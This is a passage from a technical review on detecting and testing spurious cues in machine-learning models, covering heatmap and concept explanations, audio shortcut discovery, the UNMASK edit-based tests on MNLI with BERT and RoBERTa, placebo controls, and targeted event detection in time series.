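A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class. Planted-artefact experiments are useful because this step establishes what the explanation ought to show.

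They then compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
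| Spurious against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal against spurious model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

High values are good only in the first row, where the user already suspects the tag and chooses an image that contains it. All four methods did reasonably well there.

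The last row measures false indications. The normal models almost never changed their answer when the tag appeared, yet their heatmaps moderately resembled a map of the tag alone. An engineer could easily have wrongly concluded that a normal model relied on the tag. Gradients may respond to a tag's sharp edges whether or not the tag affects the decision, but the scores cannot confirm this.

The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. This is reasonable, but the scores alone don't prove it. Three of the methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. However, we would expect some difference between any two models trained separately, and the engineer would have heatmaps from only one model, all of untagged hands.

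Guided Backpropagation scored highest in every row, including the three where a high score is bad. It seems to produce similar pictures whatever the model has learned. Earlier work cited in the paper found that methods of this type are insensitive to the weights in a network's later layers.

None of the four heatmap methods revealed the blurred background cue, even when the researchers looked for it. A blur has no outline for a heatmap to trace, and it covers much of the image. The archive's hum would probably pose the same problem, because it is present throughout a recording.

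TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false indications than the heatmaps, but it also struggled with the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for the normal and spurious models were too similar to tell apart. Ranking the training images could reveal the artefact if the test image contained it, because more of the top-ranked images then contained it too. But a user who checked only whether those images belonged to the right class would have found the result reassuring.

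Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
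|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, the explanations still helped a little, since SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating for the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could hardly rely on a tool that only moves people from approving a faulty model to being undecided about it.

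### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations may contain the information even if people can't see it. They also objected that the similarity measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and have no clear zero point. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues.

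Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each artefact they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, starting from different random weights. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 0.5 means that it found nothing useful. In theory, a perfect classifier's loss would equal

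1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure in bits of how much the two sets of explanations differ. In practice the classifiers fell too far short of perfect for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

They tested small squares, stripes and random noise on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The ranges below cover all three artefacts:

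| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the artefact | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identified the spurious models almost perfectly even in the columns for other classes, where the images did not contain the artefact or belong to the class in which the researchers had planted it. This is surprising because a person would see nothing wrong in those heatmaps.

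This answers a narrower point than the one Adebayo and colleagues raised. It is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in explanations of unrelated images. But the classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, labelled by whether each model relied on that particular artefact. An engineer would have to know the artefact already to build such a training set, and normally has only one model to examine. The classifier also labels the model as a whole without identifying the cue. And because it is itself a learned recogniser, it may respond to some incidental difference between the two sets of models.

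The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues say that the information is often imperceptible to human users, and they call for new methods to extract it. Their experiments don't show whether a classifier trained on models with one artefact could recognise a model that relied on a different one, which it would have to do to detect reliance on an unsuspected cue.

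### Naming the cue in words

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tried to get other models to describe the cue in words. They used AudioSet Strong, a collection of recordings with precise times for each sound, and chose five target sounds, each with a second sound that often accompanies it.

For each pair, they built two training sets. In the correlated set, every clip of the target also contained its companion. For example, every applause clip also contained laughter. In the clean set, no target clip contained the companion. The clips for the other four classes were the same in both sets and never contained the companion. Each class had 500 clips, split into 400 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They trained one classifier on each of the ten sets by adding a small network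 to an existing audio model.

The researchers tested each classifier with and without the companion sound to find out which shortcuts it had learned. Their score, which they call recall, averages the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target and companion | Clean training, tested without companion | Correlated training, tested with companion | Correlated training, tested without companion |
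|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog and clock | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird and wind | 0.762 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car and male speech | 0.807 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Without female speech, recall for liquid fell from 0.847 to 0.579, close to guessing. Only the 50 liquid clips differed between the two tests, so the classifier must have missed about 27 more of them without the speech. Recall for applause, bird and car fell less, but the falls were statistically significant. Recall for dog did not fall, although the clock had accompanied every dog in the training set and nothing else. The researchers therefore counted four shortcuts as learned and used the dog as a control.

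The explanation method had to recover this pattern without information about the companion sounds. It divided each clip into 100-millisecond segments, silenced different combinations of them and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, learned to predict the output from the list of silenced segments. For the explanation, the method kept the 10% of segments that mattered most for the forest's predictions and silenced the rest. This leaves about one second of sound in a ten-second clip.

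Six audio-language models, which take in sound and produce text, then described what remained of 30 clips per class. A separate language model reduced each model's descriptions of a class to five concepts that recurred within that class and set it apart from the others. The method kept only concepts that came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

| Target and companion | Concepts for the clean classifier | Concepts for the correlated classifier |
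|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | beep (4 of 6), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Dog and clock | dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird and wind | bird chirping (6) | bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car and male speech | car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | male speech (5), car engine (4) |
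| Liquid and female speech | water flowing (5) | speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which would at least prompt someone to listen to the clips. The researchers report that it never identified a companion sound for a classifier that had not learned to rely on it.

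This is the most encouraging result for unsuspected cues, because the output is a short list of words that a person can check in a minute. But "no false alarms" overstates it. For a clean classifier, the researchers checked only whether the target sound was among the concepts and ignored any others. An engineer who didn't know the classifier was clean would have seen "beep" as the leading concept for a clean applause classifier, ahead of applause itself. The researchers traced it to background music in 15 of the 30 clips, which probably sounded like a beep when the masking cut it off. If so, the explanation method created the beep. Applause was also misdescribed as "explosion", and a small dog as "sneezing".

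The agreement rule removes many errors of this kind but can also remove the right answer. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, but the other five missed it, so the vote discarded it. On its own, Audio Flamingo Next produced the expected concept for all ten classifiers. Nobody could have known in advance which model to trust, and the weakest found only two of the five expected concepts for the correlated classifiers.

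The experiment was also small, with four learned shortcuts and one control. With 50 test clips per class, most of the recall figures are uncertain by six or seven points either way, so the dog classifier may have relied slightly on the clock. The researchers tried twelve combinations of threshold and masking but report only one in detail, which will make the method look better than it is if they chose that one for its results. The planted correlations were perfect, whereas the hum in the archive had exceptions. The planted sounds also had everyday names, while a faulty cable or a particular microphone would be harder to describe. Silencing 100 milliseconds of a constant hum also leaves the rest of it in place.

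### An explanation as a hypothesis

Newer methods look inside the model for cues that a heatmap can't locate. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the relations between concepts in an image model and flags those that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased environment. People no longer need to inspect explanations, but someone still has to define an unbiased environment.

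Such methods also face the difficulty that a network may not represent a cue separately from other features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks only partly separate spurious features from others, and that the degree of separation depends on the network's design. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for interpretability methods. It notes that sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal activity into separate features, have shown promise for simple cues but often fail on data unlike the training data.

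An explanation alone can direct attention to a corner of a picture, a second of sound or a group of training images. It cannot establish that the model depends on what is there, since heatmaps from normal models also marked the tag. An unremarkable explanation does not rule out reliance on a spurious cue either, as the blurred backgrounds showed. People still have to decide whether a cue is spurious.

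The heatmap suggested that the classifier was using the horse tag. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari tested this directly and made the explanation convincing. Ravuru and Srivastava likewise follow their search for associations in text with a causal test of the model. The "beep" in the applause clips has had no such test. Half of those clips contained music, and the classifier may or may not have been using it. To find out, someone would have to remove the music from some clips, add it to others and count how often the classifier's answer changed.

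## How can one show that a model uses a cue, and not only that the data contain it?

MNLI, also known as MultiNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs, each consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to say whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Negation words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but the answer should depend on both sentences. The hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays" contradicts the premise "The shop opens every day" but follows from the premise "The shop opens only on Saturdays".

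Ravuru and Srivastava give the figure for "never" in their introduction, but in their results it belongs to a list of 21 words that also includes "no", "not" and "don't". Scaled to 3,000 pairs with equal numbers of each label, the rates they report correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 278 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,722 |

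The odds of a contradiction are 1.14 (316/278) with a negation word and 0.40 (684/1,722) without one, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86.

An engineer could count these pairs before training any model, so the odds ratio cannot show what a model has learned.

### Tests that hide the premise

The association comes from the way people wrote the sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for MNLI and for SNLI, an older collection based on photo captions. Paid workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Adding a negation is a quick way to write a false sentence. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

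To measure how well such habits predict the label, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label, and 53.9% of MNLI, compared with 35.4%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to several datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models, instead of paid workers, write the pairs.

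Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that had access to both sentences. The best of them correctly labelled 93.4% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, but only 72.7% of the pairs it had got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap suggests some reliance, but a model that followed only the classifier's cues would have mislabelled nearly all the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

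Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models use such cues. They took pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, and which therefore probably contained a cue, then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts the girl in a green field, but follows from the edited premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

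RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, so it was clearly using the premise, but its accuracy dropped to 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one. A model that uses the premise can still rely on the negation word when the premise is hard to interpret. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models sometimes rely on such cues.

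A dataset can contain cues even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word identified the label alone, but together they did, so a model given both sentences could score perfectly without understanding them.

Contrast sets were another early attempt to test what a model had learned. Experts make small changes to a test example, usually so that the correct label changes, and *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent only if it gets every version right. This tests whether the model's answer changes with the meaning. A test for reliance on a cue instead has to change the cue, keep the meaning and check whether the answer stays the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with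 language models that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was.

### How UNMASK searches for cues and tests them

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole process, from finding suspicious patterns to editing them out. Their tool, UNMASK, gives the language model GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches, without the labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns yes or no for any pair. For example, the code might test whether the hypothesis contains one of the 21 negation words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the pattern's description. After repairs and the removal of near-duplicates, 172 of 625 patterns remained.

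The next step looks for associations between patterns and labels. For each pattern and label, UNMASK builds a two-by-two table like the one above and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability, or p-value, of a table at least as lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck alone. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

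p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · 0.05

The procedure accepts the patterns with the k smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among them to about 5%. In this case, the largest accepted p-value was about 0.004.

UNMASK runs these tests on 70% of the pairs and repeats them on the other 30%. It accepts a pattern only if the odds ratio is at least 1.5 both times. The repetition removes patterns that arose by chance, like the cough in the ten applause clips, but a pattern caused by a habit of the people who wrote the sentences will pass, as the archive's hum would. UNMASK then ranks the remaining patterns and keeps ten.

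The screening step is the first to use a trained model. It tests the model on pairs in which the cue is present but the associated label is wrong, like the 278 pairs in the table with a negation word and no contradiction. If the model predicts "contradiction" significantly more often for these than for pairs without the cue, the pattern goes on to the last step. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. This is still weak evidence that the models use the cue, because sentences with negations may be harder to interpret for other reasons.

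In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The effect of an edit is

Δp = P(associated label | edited pair) − P(associated label | original pair)

The premise of one original pair is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that neither kind may, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown", and removed the word "all" from two places in the premise. The pair is still a contradiction. If a model gave the contradiction label a probability of 0.96 before the edit and 0.88 after it, Δp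 would be −0.08, or −8 percentage points.

The example also shows that a cue is hard to remove completely. The edited hypothesis contains "cannot", a negation that isn't on the list (although "can't" is), so a model that responded to negation in general would still have a cue to use. GPT-4o's instructions forbid replacing listed words with unlisted synonyms, but neither check caught this.

### Results for BERT and RoBERTa

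UNMASK confirms a pattern if the average Δp is below −3 points and a paired t-test, which compares each pair with its own edited version, gives a p-value below 0.01. These are the results for MNLI, where the average effects appear to be BERT's:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Average Δp, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by the sentences | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
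| More than half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| High overlap between the two vocabularies | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
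| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

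The tool confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Of BERT's nine, three measure word overlap and five involve negation or other absolute words, so they are not separate discoveries. The edits also remove every confirmed pattern in a pair, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the figures are upper bounds for individual patterns.

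The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio, but the tool didn't confirm it for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. The general point is right, but this row is poor evidence for it, because with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The row's average effect of −7.4 points is almost the same as the −7.9 for negation words, which the tool confirmed with 421 pairs. RoBERTa's result for the "there is" and "no" pattern is more convincing, because its effect was very close to zero across 78 pairs.

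On two collections of film reviews, patterns such as the presence of "excellent" or "worst" had high odds ratios, but UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 it could test. The average changes were under one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since sentiment words express what the label is about. In one place they also suggest that the models had learned to ignore these words. The edits cannot show that, because each edited review had to stay as positive or negative as the original. If GPT-4o replaces "excellent" with another compliment, a model that relies on compliments will give the same answer. When the researchers erased the directions for these patterns from BERT's internal features, its accuracy on one collection fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

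### Whether the repairs confirm the diagnosis

If a model relies on a cue, training it not to should help on examples where the cue misleads. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, as in "The tenant thanked the landlord" and "The landlord thanked the tenant". BERT scored 52.4% on it, little better than guessing between two answers. The best of several repairs added a small model that predicted the label from the UNMASK patterns alone, so that BERT had less to gain from learning them during training. The repair also gave extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's score by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points to 78.6%.

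This supports the finding that BERT relied on word overlap, but it provides little evidence about the value of the edits. A simpler version of the repair reached 63.8% with UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% with single words chosen by their association with the labels, without any causal test. The 60.5% comes from one training run, and results varied by several points between runs.

On CivilComments-WILDS, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the researchers used the patterns to define groups and retrained only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups did about as well. Here too, most of the gain didn't depend on the strictest causal test. One pattern failed that test for BERT, and leaving it out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7%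 to 71.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Researchers use such data to evaluate reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. Among the prompts about focus, responses of more than 300 words were associated with rejection (odds ratio 6.39). Among the safety prompts, refusals of requests for personal information were associated with preference (odds ratio 161). The case study describes such patterns as known biases of reward models, but it included no reward model, so it could not test whether any model used the associations it found in the benchmark.

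Showing that a model uses a cue requires changing the responses it scores, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does. The researchers have a language model rewrite a response to add, for example, more jargon while keeping roughly the same length. They then compare models' scores for the two versions with people's judgments of them.

### Control edits

A rewritten sentence may differ from the original in length, tone and spelling as well as in the cue. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this problem with a reward model and a cue that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote these reviews to begin with a consonant and, though instructed to change nothing else, also corrected the typos. For one review the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if beginning with a vowel had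 lowered it by two points.

Their solution was to rewrite the review a second time, so that it began with a vowel again, and to compare the two rewrites:

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Here R is the reward and Re(y, w) is review y, rewritten to begin with a vowel if w is 1 and a consonant if w is 0. Neither rewrite had typos, both scored −5.6, and the estimated effect was zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

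The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of the cue. This assumption is reasonable for typos but less so for negation, where removing "never" might soften a sentence and restoring it might not undo the softening. With the correction, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length for several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested.

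Another control is a placebo, an edit of the same kind and size that leaves the cue alone. The random patches in the experiment with X-ray laterality markers were placebos. For text, *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes checking whether an edit has a larger effect than a harmless rewording. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) includes such rewordings, such as changing active voice to passive, alongside edits that damage a paper's argument.

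UNMASK has no placebo, which is probably its most serious weakness. BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on the original MNLI pairs with the correct labels, so any new wording could lower their confidence, whether or not it removed a cue. If harmless rewordings lowered BERT's probability by 3 points on average, the effect of negation words would shrink from −7.9 to −4.9 points. RoBERTa's near-zero result for one pattern suggests that rewording alone doesn't always have a large effect, but BERT might react differently.

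Edits can also produce unnatural text, and a model may respond to the oddness. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems that retrieve documents, rewrite them and use the result to answer a question. To test whether the gain comes from the correct answer appearing in the rewritten text, the researchers cover the answer with a mask symbol. As a placebo, they cover a random stretch of the same length with the same symbol. Both texts are about equally odd, so the effect of the answer is

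Δ_remove − Δ_placebo

Length and position may need matching too. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026), adding useful passages lengthened the input by about 57 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and deleting useless ones shortened it by about 451, so the researchers also inserted irrelevant passages matched in number, length and position.

### When another model judges the meaning

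All these tests assume that the edit kept the correct label, and in UNMASK a language model checks this. Ravuru and Srivastava chose a checking model from a different company than the model that writes the edits, and did not tell it which label to expect. On 1,350 pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, its judgements matched the human majority 80.3% of the time. A person also checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label. The rate was 98% for CivilComments but 90% for the sentence pairs, where edits sometimes weakened a claim, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

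That 10% could greatly affect the result. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a model that used the meaning of both sentences and ignored the cue might lower its probability of contradiction by 80 points on each of those edits. Its average Δp would then be −8 points, about the same as BERT's result for negation words. The actual errors were borderline cases, so their effect was probably smaller, but the person checked only five edits for each pattern.

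*VoirDire* (2026), which deals with language models that grade answers, separates the parts of such a measurement:

measured change = effect of the cue + accidental change of meaning + other side effects + noise

The checks only have to keep the unwanted terms small compared with the effect of the cue, not eliminate them. They may well have done so for the overlap patterns, which have effects of up to 15 points, but it is hard to be sure for the smaller effects of negation.

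Stricter checks leave some examples untested. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) lets the editing model mark an edit as impossible, and discards rewrites that fail a second check. This protects the meaning, but the result applies only to examples that can be edited. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reward models, assigns a sensitivity of zero to a response when no valid edit exists, which treats an untested response as if it had passed.

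There is also more than one way to remove a word. "Never opens" could become "stays closed" or "fails to open", and a model may respond differently to each. *Compared to What?* points out that the cue's effect then isn't uniquely defined, and suggests trying several wordings to see whether the effect is stable.

### Cues that a model ought to use

Reliance on a cue isn't always a fault, even when perfect edits and controls establish it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a film review, from cues whose effect depends on context, such as negation. An ideal reader would ignore the punctuation but would need the word "not" to understand "The dog is not asleep", even though that word doesn't determine the label on its own. If deleting "not" changed the model's answer, that would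 prove that the model uses the word, and the model would be right to change its answer. UNMASK's edits are more informative because they are meant to preserve the label, so a large change suggests that the model depends too heavily on particular words.

Researchers also disagree about which correlations to call spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the causal definition with a second one, which counts any single word that predicts the label as a spurious cue, because language gets its meaning from words in combination. The word "excellent" in a film review is spurious under the second definition, but presumably not under the causal one.

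No edit can settle that disagreement, as UNMASK's results for toxic comments illustrate. Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by about 67 points. If the edited comments were still toxic, BERT is bad at recognising toxicity without insults. But GPT-4o had proposed the pattern as one the task doesn't require, and few moderators would agree that insults are irrelevant to whether a comment is toxic.

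## When is a change in the data an event that matters to someone?

BERT's reliance on insults is a fault only if moderators don't count insults as part of toxicity. Whether a change in a continuous stream is a meaningful event also depends on how the detector's users define one. That dependence is easier to overlook, because the detector can run before anyone has decided which changes matter.

### Looking for any change

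Suppose the radio archive wants an alarm whenever applause starts in a live broadcast. A simple method that needs no labels compares the latest C readings (the current window) with the R readings just before them (the reference window). A two-sample test reduces the difference to a single number, and the detector raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold.

A detector that looks for changes in the sound can find applause, but it can also react to rain on the roof or a new presenter. More data makes this problem worse, because the detector can then pick up smaller changes. Suppose the average loudness rises by a tenth of a standard deviation from one window to the next. With 100 independent readings in each window, the rise amounts to 0.7 standard errors, and a test will usually miss it. With 10,000 in each, it amounts to 7 standard errors, and almost any test for loudness will report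 it, even though the rise is no more important to the archive than before.

*Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) uses blood glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes, taken about every five minutes for 50 hours. An insulin pump kept the levels from staying dangerous for long, so no alarm was needed. The researchers used the first 100 readings as the reference and ran four standard monitoring methods on the rest. All four raised an alarm before any reading had left the range of 4 to 12 millimoles per litre, which the researchers treated as normal. The comparison is a little harsh because the reference readings came from a night without meals, but a monitor for daily use has to handle the changes that meals cause.

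Their own method lets the user choose a tolerance Δ and raises an alarm only on evidence that the average has moved further than that from its starting value μ₁. It tests whether

|μₙ − μ₁| ≤ Δ at every time n

The standard methods correspond to Δ = 0. Because hardly any real average stays exactly constant, these methods will raise an alarm sooner or later. With Δ = 4, the new method raised none. *Practically significant change points in high dimension* (2025) notes that the choice of Δ, which is not a statistical matter, depends on the problem and needs careful discussion in each application.

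Preston, Protopapas and Brodley (2009), in *Event Discovery in Time Series*, define an event purely by statistics, as an interval that differs significantly from the background noise. They searched 110,568 records of starlight, and all the known events ranked in the top 1% of the results. This definition suits astronomers who hope to find something new and can inspect the top 1% themselves. It also guards against seeing meaning in coincidences. The paper cites the US Navy's decision to ground all its F-14 aircraft after a cluster of crashes that, according to a later analysis, had probably occurred by chance. But a change can pass this statistical test without being important, as rain on the archive's roof easily would.

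### The targeted detector

Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, use labels to tell the detector which changes to look for. Their method has four steps:

1. People mark the events of interest in a recorded stretch of the stream.
2. A classifier learns from these labels to give each moment a score s, which estimates the probability that the moment belongs to an event.
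3. The detector adds up the log-odds of the scores in the current window: d = Σ ln(sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ)).
4. It raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold.

The sum comes from a likelihood ratio. Let p₁(x) be the probability density of a reading x during an event and p₀(x) its density in quiet periods. If readings are independent, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up, as they did for the clapping and the hum, so each reading contributes ln(p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)). By Bayes' rule, ln(sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)) equals ln(p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)) plus a constant that depends only on how common events are, and the threshold can absorb the constant. The formula no longer includes the reference window, so this version of the detector measures how closely the latest readings resemble past events rather than how much the readings have changed.

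To test the method, they simulated a stream in which events are hard to notice. Quiet readings follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Event readings come with equal probability from one of two narrower normal distributions, centred at +0.9 and −0.9, each with variance 0.19. The event readings also have mean 0, and their variance is 0.9² + 0.19 = 1. Standard tests for a shift in the average or the spread therefore have little chance of detecting an event. Only the shape of the distribution differs, because event readings bunch around +0.9 and −0.9:

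| Reading x | p₁(x)/p₀(x) | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | −1.30 |
| +0.9 or −0.9 | 1.72 | +0.54 |
| +2 or −2 | 0.35 | −1.05 |

A single reading is weak evidence. On average, a quiet reading contributes about −0.28 and an event reading about +0.19. Over a window of 20 readings, the total averages about −5.5 for quiet data and +3.8 for an event, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

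### How often random alarms succeed

Stuetzle and colleagues compared the targeted detector with a general one based on the Kolmogorov test, which responds to any difference between the readings in the window and the quiet distribution. They counted an event as detected if an alarm came within W moments of its start. The hit rate is the share of events detected, and the false alarm rate is the share of event-free moments with an alarm.

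They also included a no-skill detector, "the proverbial monkey", which ignores the data and raises an alarm with probability a at every moment. Its false alarm rate is a. The probability that it raises no alarm at a given moment is 1 − a. Its alarms are independent, so the probability that it raises none in W moments is (1 − a)^W, and its hit rate is

1 − (1 − a)^W

For a = 0.05 and W = 20, the monkey raises an alarm at only one moment in twenty but detects 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the events. At a = 0.01, it still detects 18%.

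With W and C both set to 20, the targeted detector did much better than the other two. The general detector was only slightly better than the monkey at very low false alarm rates, and worse at moderate ones. This is surprising, because the Kolmogorov test has some power to distinguish the two distributions.

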